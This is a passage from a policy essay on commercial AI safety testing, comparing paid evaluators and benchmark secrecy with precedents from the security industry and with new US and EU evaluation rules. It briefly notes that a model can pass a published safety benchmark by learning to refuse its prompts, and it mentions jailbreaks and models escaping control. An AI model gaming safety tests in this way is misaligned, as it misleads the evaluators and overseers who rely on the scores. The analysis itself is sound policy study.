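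FAR.AI, a nonprofit that ran different tests, also found that OpenAI's model was much better protected than Google's, which makes favoritism a less likely explanation for OpenAI's good scores. The agreement is only rough, because FAR.AI tested older models and looked at jailbreaks, which are a different problem from cheating. Developers that pay for outside testing may also spend more on safety in general, in which case Gray Swan's customers would do well on anyone's test.

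Gray Swan has a commercial reason to publish either way. The tracker includes press kits for journalists with charts, logo files and a ready-made citation, and a developer with a poor score can buy testing and a guardrail from Gray Swan. In the formula, a bad result about a company that isn't yet a customer has a large R and almost no V. Gray Swan therefore has the strongest incentive to publish bad results about prospective customers and the weakest incentive to publish them about existing ones. Even if it publishes bad scores for companies that aren't clients, it could still be withholding bad scores for those that are.

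Researchers could test this the way Jiang and colleagues tested bond ratings. They would need two evaluators that score the same models, and a developer that becomes a customer of only one. If that evaluator's scores for the developer then improved relative to the other's, payment would be a likely cause. This test is impossible for now with Gray Swan and FAR.AI, because it would require dated client lists and several years of overlapping results.

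## What happened when security tools and product tests were commercialized

Computer security went through similar changes earlier. Since 2005, the owners of several free security tools have turned them partly or wholly into paid products, and software vendors have tried to control published tests of their products since the 1980s. Some of the resulting disputes ended in court. It is now mostly clear which free alternatives survived, but less clear how much the paid versions improved.

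### How Tenable closed Nessus

Nessus is a vulnerability scanner, a program that checks the computers on a network for known security flaws. Renaud Deraison released it in 1998. Edge (2009) explains in *OpenVAS replacing Nessus in Debian* that such a scanner has a core program and a large set of plugins, each of which tests for a flaw. The core corresponds roughly to a benchmark's harness and the plugins to its test items. Nessus's licence was the GPL, which lets anyone copy and change the code as long as any version they distribute is on the same terms.

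In 2003 Deraison co-founded a company, Tenable, and could then work on Nessus full time without worrying about the rent, as he recalls in Tenable's *Nessus turns 10!*. The company closed the scanner in stages:

- In late 2004 it began selling immediate access to new plugins. Everyone else had to wait seven days, according to NewsForge's *Nessus 3.0 to abandon GPL licensing*.
- In February 2005 it told consultants to fax in a permission form before using Nessus for clients.
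- In October 2005 it announced that Nessus 3 would still cost nothing but would no longer be open source.
- In 2008 it ended the free plugin feed for businesses, which then needed a subscription listed at $1,200 a year. Tenable (2008) gave home users new plugins without the delay.

The basic free edition now scans only five computers, according to Tenable's *License Utilization*.

Deraison said in Slashdot's *Nessus Closes Source* (2005) that the company was "good money-wise", so money doesn't seem to have been the immediate problem. He said the company closed the source because it was annoyed with competitors who repackaged its product, and because "virtually nobody" had helped to improve the core program in six years. In *Nessus closes source => How to help open source projects*, Fyodor (2005) passed this on to users of Nmap, another free security tool, as a warning that open source depends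 on users contributing as well as benefiting.

Some users thought the complaint was unfair. One told the Nessus mailing list that volunteers had concentrated on plugins and might have worked on the core if they had known that Tenable would close it. The same user accused Tenable of rejecting free plugins that it wanted to sell. George Theall, who had written dozens of plugins before joining the company, remembered only one or two rejections, each because another volunteer had already done the same work. Outsiders evidently seldom helped with the core, but Deraison's own history credits them with some major features, including the code that let Nessus log into remote machines.

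Nessus got better after it was commercialized. Deraison announced that version 3 was on average twice as fast as version 2 on a local network, and later said that it was often five or ten times as fast. The number of plugins grew from over 20,000 in 2008 to 329,044 in May 2026, by Tenable's count. The increase overstates the growth in coverage, because one flaw can need up to ten plugins, for example one for each version of Linux. Deraison was also surprised to find that the code improved after he closed it. Users could no longer investigate crashes, so the company had to build better diagnostic tools, though he admits that an open project could have built them too.

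All these figures come from Tenable, and nobody can say how an open Nessus would have developed. Still, Deraison recalled that about two people worked on the core before the change, and they could hardly have kept up with two decades of new software.

### OpenVAS and its own paid feed

The GPL let anyone continue developing the last open version of Nessus. Several groups tried in 2006, and only one of these forks, OpenVAS, is still active, according to Greenbone, the German company that now leads its development. For two years the project did little more than tidy up the code.

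The plugins were the hard part of the fork because many had separate licences. When Greenbone and two other companies began building a reliable feed in 2008, they first removed several thousand tests whose licences were unclear or incompatible. By August 2009 the fork, OpenVAS, was good enough for Debian's Nessus maintainer to propose replacing Nessus with it. A report on Debian's security mailing list said that OpenVAS could do almost everything the old free feed could do remotely, and much more.

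Nessus users therefore waited more than three years for a good free replacement, and building one took companies and public money. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had supported earlier work on Nessus by Greenbone's founders, and has since signed a framework contract that lets federal agencies buy Greenbone's products.

In 2017 Greenbone changed its rules for much the same reason as Tenable. Other companies were passing off its scanner and tests as their own, and only a minority of them contributed or complied properly with the licence. Greenbone moved test development in-house and left tests for business products out of the free feed. In exchange, free users got the remaining tests daily instead of two weeks late.

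The free feed has since received far fewer new tests. Dora (2026), in *New VT creation dropped sharply in 2026-01*, counted the feed's tests by creation date. The monthly figures add up to 1,996 new tests in 2025, but only 11 from February through July 2026. New tests for Microsoft's monthly security updates had stopped. A reply on Greenbone's forum, apparently from the company, called the drop intentional, though perhaps not permanent, and said the aim was "to increase awareness of Enterprise offerings". Some Linux systems still get new checks through a separate component.

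Dora had noticed the lack of new tests only by counting, because the software still reported that the feed was up to date and thousands of old tests changed every month. Greenbone's public comparison of the two feeds still lists Microsoft Office as covered by the free one. A scanner without new tests finds fewer flaws, which can make a system look more secure than it is. An old safety benchmark can likewise make an AI model look safer than it is.

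### OSVDB

The Open Source Vulnerability Database, or OSVDB, was a free public catalogue of security flaws that opened in 2004. Its founders hoped that a thousand professionals would each give 15 minutes a week. In practice two volunteers did more than 95% of the work in the early years, according to one of them, Jericho (2020), in *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned*. (Jericho is the pen name of Brian Martin, who also worked for the company that later took over the data.)

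In December 2007 OSVDB began asking companies to pay if they used its data in products. For the next few years none did. Many used automated scripts to copy the data from the website instead, and one company that was clearly making good money from it offered $20. In 2011 OSVDB partnered with a company called Risk Based Security, which hired staff to enter the data and gave much of it back to the public site. By November 2013 the catalogue had more than 100,000 entries, over 20,000 more than the US-funded CVE list. But potential customers kept asking why they should pay for data they could copy.

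Public updates to OSVDB stopped in May 2015, and months later nobody had complained. The project closed in April 2016. Martin said in a statement quoted by SecurityWeek that the industry "simply did not want to contribute and support such an effort". Risk Based Security continued the work as a paid database, VulnDB.

CIO's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down* includes a less flattering account, apparently by HD Moore, who had announced the project in 2002. According to this account, it was clear by about 2005 that OSVDB wouldn't stay open. Its leader, Jake Kouns, is said to have preferred hiring cheap editors abroad to working with the security community, and then to have started Risk Based Security with an exclusive licence to the data. The two accounts describe mostly the same events but differ on whether the community abandoned the project or Kouns pushed it away.

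Users lost the site, its updates, and a numbering system that some had built into their own products. Several offered to take the database over, but the project refused to release a full copy, so nobody could fork it. Jericho argued that volunteers had signed over their contributions, which he put at less than 0.01% of the data. (On 100,000 entries that would be fewer than ten, so it is probably a figure of speech.)

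The paid database seems to have been better. Jericho says Risk Based Security collected about twice as many flaws as CVE on less than a third of the budget. He had an interest in saying so, but a paid team plausibly did more than two exhausted volunteers had.

### Semgrep and Opengrep

Semgrep searches a program's source code for patterns that suggest security flaws. Like Nessus, it has an engine and a set of tests, called rules. In December 2024 the company that makes it, also called Semgrep, restricted its rules to a customer's internal use, so that other vendors could no longer build them into competing products (Semgrep, 2024). It also moved some experimental features and some details of the output to its commercial engine. The basic engine stayed open source, and the free edition still came with more than 2,800 rules.

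Semgrep co-founder Luke O'Malley said that a few companies had been redistributing the rules in breach of the existing licence. Codacy's *Opengrep vs. Semgrep* (2025) quotes that licence as already including a "Commons Clause", which restricts resale, so the rules had not been fully open before. Most people who only scanned their own code lost little. But the new licence also covered rules that volunteers had contributed, and the fork's backers complained in The Stack's *Semgrep “rug pull” triggers fork storm* that developers would now think twice before helping open-source projects.

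More than ten competing security companies announced the fork, Opengrep, on 23 January 2025, as Babu (2025) reported in *Security Rivals Unite to Launch “Opengrep” Following Semgrep Clampdown*. One critic said that most of the backers had never contributed any code. Another, quoted in InfoQ's *Opengrep Forks Semgrep to Liberate Rulesets After License Change* (2025), predicted that rivals funded by venture capital would eventually fall out.

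So far they haven't, or not badly enough to stop work on Opengrep. It had 43 releases in its first year, and new versions were still coming out in October 2026. Mostrous, one of its three maintainers, reports in *One year of Opengrep* that it scans large collections of code 25–74% faster than before. The maintainers did most of the work, while 17 outsiders submitted 29 of the 318 sets of changes, or about 9%. This suggests that Deraison's complaint about volunteers would apply here too. But several companies need the engine for their own products, so they have a reason to keep paying for it.

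Semgrep later made some of the same technical changes as Opengrep, including support for Windows. It may have planned them anyway, but competition from a fork can plausibly improve the original. There is no good independent evidence on whether Semgrep's paid version improved because of the new licence.

A free tool can survive without becoming proprietary. In 2024 the security company Checkmarx hired the three leaders of ZAP, a free program for testing websites. According to Codacy, ZAP is still open source and has weekly releases. For now, Checkmarx's customers are in effect paying for a tool that everyone can use, though the company could change this arrangement.

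### DeWitt clauses

Vendors can also try to control what others publish about their products. The best-known method began with a university benchmark. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill at the University of Wisconsin tested several database systems, including DeWitt's own research system, DIRECT, and named the products in their published results.

In *That time Oracle tried to have a professor fired*, Luu reproduces some of the figures. They measure how long each system took to do a join, which combines matching records from two tables, so lower figures are better. An index, like the one in a book, should speed up the search for matching records.

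| System | Join without an index | Join with a primary index |
|---|---|---|
| Ingres (commercial version) | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| SQL/DS (IBM) | 2.2 | 0.92 |
| Ingres (university version) | 10.2 | 2.11 |
| DIRECT (DeWitt's system) | 10.2 | 10.21 |
| IDM (with accelerator) | Over 300 | 0.39 |
| Oracle | Over 300 | 7.94 |

Without an index, Oracle took more than 130 times as long as IBM's system. The test doesn't look rigged in its creators' favor, since their own system, DIRECT, was slower than IBM's on both joins and slower than Oracle on the second.

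In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt says that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, called the head of his department and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university didn't. Vendors soon began adding a clause to their licences, later known as the DeWitt clause, that barred customers from publishing benchmark results. Microsoft's version for SQL Server, quoted in *The Devil's in the DeWitt Clause* (Moran, 2003), said customers "may not disclose the results of any benchmark test" without Microsoft's prior written approval. According to DeWitt, IBM still had no such clause in 2002. IBM deserves credit for that, though its product had done well in the tests, so it also had less to fear from them.

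Publishing benchmark results that named products did a lot of good while it lasted. DeWitt's *The Wisconsin Benchmark* describes "benchmark wars" in which each vendor answered its rivals' numbers with new ones. The vendors wasted some time on this, but they also had to fix weaknesses in their systems, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. The same researchers later released two benchmarks that they each tested on only one system, to avoid another war, and vendors ignored both. DeWitt concluded that being "gun shy" had been a mistake.

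The clauses lasted for decades, and some companies still use them. Databricks (2021) dropped its own and called on other vendors to do the same. It had just set an official speed record, so the timing was good for inviting comparisons. Its rival Snowflake made a similar change soon afterward, according to Cube. In AI, one of the hosting companies in Iterate.ai's test also bans benchmarking.

### The New York ruling on review bans

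In 1999 the online magazine Network World Fusion reviewed six firewalls, programs that block unwanted network traffic. One was Gauntlet, from Network Associates, the company behind McAfee antivirus software. The magazine had apparently asked permission to review Gauntlet and been refused. The review was unfavorable, and the company protested, quoting its terms, which barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent.

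New York's attorney general investigated Network Associates and took it to court. The January 2003 decision, reproduced in full in FindLaw's *The People of the State of New York v. Network Associates, Inc*, went mostly against the company. The judge ordered it to stop selling software with those terms, to give the attorney general 30 days' notice before adding any new restriction on reviews, and to report how many copies it had sold with the old restriction.

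The court's reasoning was much narrower than a ban on DeWitt clauses, though people sometimes remember the case as one. Network Associates had printed the restriction on its disks under the phrase "rules and regulations", and the separate licence agreement didn't mention it. The wording was deceptive because a customer could reasonably have thought that a law prohibited bad reviews. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* points out that the court also treated the restriction as unenforceable but didn't explain why. A vendor that put the same restriction clearly in its contract would have had a better defense. Microsoft's clause was still in the SQL Server licence three months later.

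Network Associates had replaced the ban with a request that testers contact the company first. It had one reasonable argument for this, which was that products change often and results for an old version can mislead readers. The same is true of AI models. That argument justifies checking the version before a test, but not letting the vendor veto the results.

### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

NSS Labs, a testing company, sold private tests to security vendors and also publicly ranked their products. CrowdStrike, which makes computer security software, paid NSS for several rounds of private tests. NSS then told CrowdStrike that it would test the product publicly, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Judge Sleet Denies Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction* (2017).

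CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs on 10 February 2017, four days before a conference at which NSS planned to release the results. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017), the company wanted to bar NSS from using CrowdStrike's software in any public test and from publishing any document about it. The judge refused on 13 February, and NSS published the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017).

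CrowdStrike's product came 12th out of 13 and got a "caution" rating. Readers had to pay $2,500 for the full comparison, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

The bad result that CrowdStrike seemed to be trying to bury was weak. NSS admitted at the time that the rating might have been different if the product had completed the test, as quoted in *Crowdstrike fails NSS Advanced Endpoint Protection Group Test...yes or no?* (Security Admin (NetSec), 2017). The two companies settled in 2019, and NSS withdrew its assessment. It acknowledged that the assessment was inaccurate because the test was incomplete and the testers hadn't properly switched on the product's protective features.

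NSS signed the retraction as part of a settlement, perhaps partly to end an expensive lawsuit, so it isn't the same as an independent finding. Even so, CrowdStrike was probably right about the test and wrong to ask a court to suppress it in advance. For two years, outsiders had no good way to settle the question because they couldn't rerun the test.

In 2018 NSS brought an antitrust case against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and an industry group that sets standards for such tests, claiming that they had conspired to avoid testers who wouldn't follow those standards. It later dropped the case against the group, Symantec and ESET. A judge refused the group's request for legal costs in April 2020, according to Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al*. NSS closed that October and blamed the pandemic. The years of litigation probably hurt the company, but there is no public evidence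 that they caused the closure.

### Vendors who leave the test

A vendor can avoid a bad result by not taking part. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, tests security products by imitating the methods of real hacking groups, then publishes what each product detected. Participation is voluntary, and vendors pay a fee. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks, three of the largest vendors, withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their own products and customers.

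Low scores don't clearly explain the withdrawals, since SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had both advertised 100% detection in the previous round. Preparing for the test takes skilled staff a long time, and a perfect score does little to distinguish a vendor when several can claim one. The vendors may have withdrawn as much because the test had become less valuable as because they feared it. Either way, customers can no longer compare these products with the others on that year's attacks.

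### Deadlines and bug bounties

Coordinated disclosure is security researchers' standard way to publish a flaw without helping attackers too much. The person who finds the flaw tells the vendor privately and sets a deadline, then publishes when it passes, whether or not the vendor has fixed the problem. This gives the vendor time to protect its customers but doesn't let it delay publication indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.

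Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their products. The payments attract more people to the work and give them a reason not to sell what they find to criminals. But many programs pay only if the finder keeps quiet until the company agrees to publication. A company that never agrees faces no publication deadline, and so has much less pressure to fix the flaw.

In 2019 the researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that a malicious website could switch on the camera of a Mac user who had installed Zoom. Zoom offered him a bounty, but he turned it down because the terms would have stopped him from publishing even after a fix. He gave Zoom 90 days and then published his findings. Zoom had at first defended the component that made the attack possible, but removed it within days of publication.

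Payment and publication can go together. A company could pay a bounty and still let the finder publish after a fixed period, and some do. What matters is whether a date or the company decides when the public finds out. In AI testing it is often the company. OpenAI's 2025 contract terms required its approval before outside assessors could publish, and participants in Gray Swan's private arenas sign nondisclosure agreements. Both arrangements are closer to a confidential bounty than to coordinated disclosure. (Legal protection for people who test AI models without an invitation is a separate problem.)

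### How well the comparison with AI holds

Publishing a security test usually does little to weaken it. A software vendor can read a Nessus plugin line by line, but the reliable way to pass it is to fix the flaw, and anyone can then rerun the plugin to check. A model can pass a published safety benchmark by learning to refuse its prompts and little else. Tenable delayed its plugins to make money, but the owner of a safety benchmark also has a technical reason for secrecy. The history of Nessus therefore makes secrecy look harder to justify than it is for AI safety benchmarks.

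Fixes to models are also less final than security patches. A patch usually closes a particular hole, while the tests of reworded HarmBench requests suggest that safety training can leave many similar ones open. And if a model's weights are public, people can keep using the old version. A 90-day deadline makes sense when most users will have installed a patch by then. For a model with no reliable fix, publishing the full attack after 90 days could help attackers more than users, though the tester could still publish the failure rate.

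Forks are a weaker safeguard for benchmarks than for software. The OpenVAS developers lost thousands of plugins but could write new ones, because the flaws were public knowledge. Nobody outside Gray Swan can recreate the private scenarios behind its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Another group could write scenarios on the same subjects, but the scores wouldn't be comparable with the old ones. OSVDB is the closer precedent, since its users couldn't continue the database without a copy of the data. Others can extend HarmBench and DecodingTrust, because their items are already public.

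Even then, somebody has to fund the work. The two forks that survived, OpenVAS and Opengrep, both had backing from companies that sold products based on the code. A free safety benchmark might survive in the same way if several rival testing companies needed it, but these companies now mostly compete by writing their own private tests.

The biggest difference may be access to the product being tested. Network World Fusion could review a firewall against its maker's wishes because it had a copy to run. Most leading AI models run only on their developers' or partners' computers, so a developer can close a tester's account, and nobody can test an unreleased model without permission. CrowdStrike asked a judge to stop a test and was refused, but an AI developer can often stop one without going to court. Open-weight models are the exception, because a tester who has downloaded one can keep testing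 it even if the developer dislikes the results.

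## Shared rules and practices for evaluation across the field

The field had no shared standard of evidence for AI safety before commercial testing, so commercial testing can't have displaced one. Developers were already choosing their own tests while academics published dozens of free benchmarks. Governments and evaluators have since begun to write rules for outside evaluation. Most of these rules cover who may examine a developer, and few would stop a company from testing a model while selling its developer a guardrail.

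### Open benchmarks in model reports

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. As of March 2024, evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of them.

The Stanford group then chose five open benchmarks and looked for results on 24 prominent models, reported either by the developers or by the benchmarks' creators. Counting the entries in their table gives these totals:

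| Benchmark | What it tests | Models with a result | Result for an older version only | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Social bias, with 58,492 questions | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| HarmBench | Resistance to harmful requests | 3 | 3 | 18 |
| XSTest | Refusing too much or too little | 5 | 2 | 17 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Replies to 38,961 attacks from red teaming | 3 | 0 | 21 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Refusal of 100 plainly harmful prompts | 2 | 2 | 20 |

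Of 120 possible results, 17 (14%) existed for the current model. Thirteen models, including GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama 3.1, had no results on any of the five benchmarks. Only Anthropic's own models had results on Anthropic's red-teaming data.

Scores are missing for 13 models, whose developers may have run these benchmarks without publishing the results, or published scores on other benchmarks. Either way, a customer couldn't have compared the models on these tests.

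Kaiyom and colleagues were able to fill the gaps by running all five benchmarks on all 24 models because the items were public. If a test is private, only its owner can fill such gaps. The researchers also complained about secrecy unrelated to selling tests. The UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five unnamed models, and outsiders couldn't corroborate the pre-release tests that METR and Apollo Research had run.

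Developers' safety reports now often include private tests from outside organizations such as METR. It is less clear whether these tests have replaced open benchmarks, because a developer might stop reporting an old benchmark only because every new model passes it.

An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 may make this easier to track. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The summaries must be machine-readable, so researchers could compare them across developers. But the law doesn't require developers to name the benchmarks, and a vague sentence about outside testing might be enough to comply.

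### What industry evaluators use instead

Four of the five benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed between November 2025 and January 2026 worked in industry. They described companies using red teaming, records of what users had done, and user feedback to decide whether a product is safe, but not published benchmarks.

These sources suit a company's needs better in some ways. A team that runs a mental health chatbot can learn more from its own users' conversations than from a general list of harmful prompts. The team can also settle what counts as harm by adopting a policy, while a public benchmark needs wider agreement, which is hard to get. One participant building a mental health benchmark found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. The project needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labeling.

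Another participant thought such disagreement was part of safety itself, not an error to remove. For example, people in different countries recognize different stereotypes, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer may record only the views of the people who labeled it.

Some participants also doubted that benchmark scores meant much. One saw companies' safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign", with no clear consequence for a bad score. Another worried that benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety, but still wanted independent ones that could hold developers to account. A company's internal tests can't provide that independent check, even if they fit the product well.

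Li and colleagues point out that public assessment and internal testing have been diverging in computing since the 1980s. A paid outside test may therefore replace a developer's own private test more often than it replaces an open benchmark. If so, it could improve the evidence, because someone outside the company would at least have seen the failures. However, the participants were describing their own work, not the whole industry's.

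### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Commercial evaluation still uses public tests. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index that combines four public tests with one of its own. The company adapted the public tests, which are FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Its own test checks whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

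The index rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The choice of weight can decide a ranking. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 98%. In a simple weighted average where refusals count double, B wins:

- A: (2 × 95 + 70) / 3 = 86.7
- B: (2 × 85 + 98) / 3 = 89.3

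If refusals count four times as much, A wins 90.0 to 87.6. These weights are invented. Neither weighting is wrong, and a hospital and a novelist might reasonably want different ones.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety filters. This is realistic, because a criminal who downloads a model can leave the filter out. But a proprietary model's score can include the protection of a filter, so differences in the index's scores may not come from the models alone.

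The index launched with a list of risks that Artificial Analysis drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from 24 other organizations, including Gray Swan, Goodfire, CrowdStrike and Scale AI, which also created FORTRESS. The first version covers harms that these industry partners identified and that almost everyone condemns. It leaves bias, manipulation and data privacy for later.

Companies that sell tests and protection know a lot about attacks, so it makes sense to consult them. They could also benefit if the index emphasizes the risks their products address. There is no sign that any partner influenced a model's score.

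### AILuminate's hidden and reserve prompts

MLCommons' AILuminate is the closest thing to a common safety test that no single company owns. It began in 2024 with an open trial version, v0.5, and its prompts now range from a free demo set to a confidential set used for official results. MLCommons plans to charge for official runs, so AILuminate is an alternative to single-vendor tests but not to commercial testing.

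MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that can replace the official ones over time. The first sealed-environment trial with Google DeepMind used this reserve. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in summer 2026. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the replies. It gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score.

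The trial was a test of the technology, so the missing score isn't evidence that anyone suppressed a bad result. But a developer could use the same arrangement for years without the public learning anything about its models. A contract would have to require publishing the results as well as keeping the prompts from the developer.

### NIST's blind tests

NIST announced AITE, its program of hidden tests, on 27 July 2026. Developers that submit a model receive detailed results and comparisons with other systems. Researchers can contribute a dataset, and NIST will test leading models on it and send the researchers the measurements.

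This exchange could help academics who have written a good benchmark and don't want to start a company, because they could keep the items secret and still learn how leading models perform. But it wouldn't pay them for writing the items, and it might not pay for replacements.

AITE is not yet a substitute for a safety benchmark. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* lists its first subjects as quantum science, genomics and video tasks for public safety. The video tasks test how well a model helps with public safety work, not whether the model is safe. NIST plans to add language tasks later and to expand the program in four phases.

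Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor result can decline to take part. NIST warns that results on a small number of datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing them doesn't imply government approval.

### Industry money without industry's choice of evaluator

Tech Policy Press proposes a common fund that would get its first money from the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by leading developers. The fund would need to be separate from the forum. Otherwise, the developers would still choose their evaluators, but as a group.

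A pooled fund also gives less protection if contributions are voluntary. If one developer supplies 40% of the money and threatens to leave after a bad report, every evaluator the fund supports has a reason to worry, including those that have never tested that developer's models. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

Kalkar and colleagues would also use such a fund for disputes. When a developer contests a technical finding, the fund's administrator would choose a second evaluator that had no part in the original work and pay it from a protected reserve. This would prevent the original evaluator from reviewing its own finding and the developer from hiring a more sympathetic expert.

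AVERI's executive director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a simpler rule, in which companies under audit "can pay but not select". AVERI refuses cash from leading AI developers and their executives, but accepts free use of models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a much smaller conflict of interest than a large contract, though an evaluator with a small budget might still find the free use hard to give up.

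Developers have so far described outside assessment as something to use selectively. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* recommends it "where appropriate", to confirm a developer's claims, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. These are good reasons to hire an evaluator, but a developer that decides when they apply can choose to skip outside assessment.

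### Voluntary standards for evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own independence. When it launched, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organizations, promised a new standard for independent evaluations (Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*). The standard, AEF-1, is voluntary for companies.

The forum's later conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer are quite strict, especially the ban on other significant business with that developer. The conditions would bind a developer only if it chose to sign a contract that included them.

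The July 2026 guidance on methods from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has government backing but no legal force. For example, it advises evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of items and report results on another. As a starting point, they might use 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keep 20–30% for the final test. Otherwise, the reported results can reflect how well the evaluator tuned its prompts to a particular set of questions.

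The guidance has no section on payment or conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could follow it fully while selling guardrails to the developers whose models it tests. The guidance also leaves out red teaming, tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and tests of how models tend to behave, which together make up most of what safety benchmarks measure.

Members of the network have published shorter pieces on related questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to explain what they meant to test and which kinds of use their results apply to. Evaluators could do this for most private benchmarks without revealing the test items. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute favors as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive material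 such as weapons-related data and working jailbreaks.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A private benchmark could meet that requirement if only a regulator needs to be able to rerun the test, but not if the public does too.

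The code's effect on commercial evaluators depends heavily on who counts as qualified and independent. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still gathering views on this. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on requirements for outside evaluators of models that pose systemic risk. The AI Office could decide that a company that sells a guardrail to a developer may not evaluate that developer's models, or that it may do so if it discloses the contract.

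### Illinois's compulsory audits

Illinois has the strictest rule so far, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer is large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

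- **Payment:** The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results.
- **Conflicts:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The report must list the people involved and any conflicts they have.
- **Access:** The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
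- **Disclosure:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The developer may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. Excessive redactions could therefore be hard to detect, although the developer must keep the full version for as long as it offers the model, plus five years.

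The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's section on safety frameworks, including the developer's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, but doesn't have to test the model. The law defines these risks as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helps someone with weapons or escapes control. The audit doesn't cover a chatbot's occasional dangerous medical advice, though the chatbot might do badly on an ordinary safety benchmark.

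The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. For the smallest company that qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about a published report that finds serious violations than about the fine.

New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped from the law during negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois legislators also faced strong lobbying, though Anthropic and OpenAI didn't take part.

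### California's voluntary system and the federal proposals

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides for state approval of AI evaluators but does not require anyone to hire them. The state has until January 2028 to work out how to designate these "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems.

The text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) allows an approved evaluator to charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator must manage conflicts of interest and be free of the company's control. The state must have procedures for suspending or removing an evaluator whose conflicts damage its independence.

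SB 813 would also give the state information about private tests. An evaluator applying for approval must list the benchmarks, measures and methods it plans to use. Once approved, it must send the state and the legislature a yearly summary of its methods and report any change in funding that affects its independence. It may black out trade secrets in that summary, so the public might learn little about the test items. But a state official could ask why an evaluator had dropped a test that a major client kept failing.

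Developers have a reason to take part even though SB 813 doesn't require it. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an earlier audit, although the audit doesn't settle the case. Connecticut has a pilot program for up to five approved evaluators and offers similar support in civil cases to companies that pass. These incentives could increase demand for independent testing, but they could also make lenient evaluators more attractive, because a favorable report would be useful in court.

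A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, who must sign up by 2029. A 2025 version of the bill would generally have barred auditors from examining companies in which they had a financial interest, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. The law as passed also includes independence standards, according to CIO Dive.

In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, which two members of Congress released as a discussion draft in June 2026, also calls for audits twice a year, by evaluators that NIST's AI center has licensed. It would override some state AI laws.

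Strict independence rules could leave very few people eligible to do this work. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and closely connected to the staff of leading developers. Accountants can examine a company's internal controls, but they may not know whether a test for biological weapons risk is sound. Legislators may have to choose between evaluators with some conflicts of interest and evaluators with too little expertise, at least for the first few years.

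### Legal protection for testers

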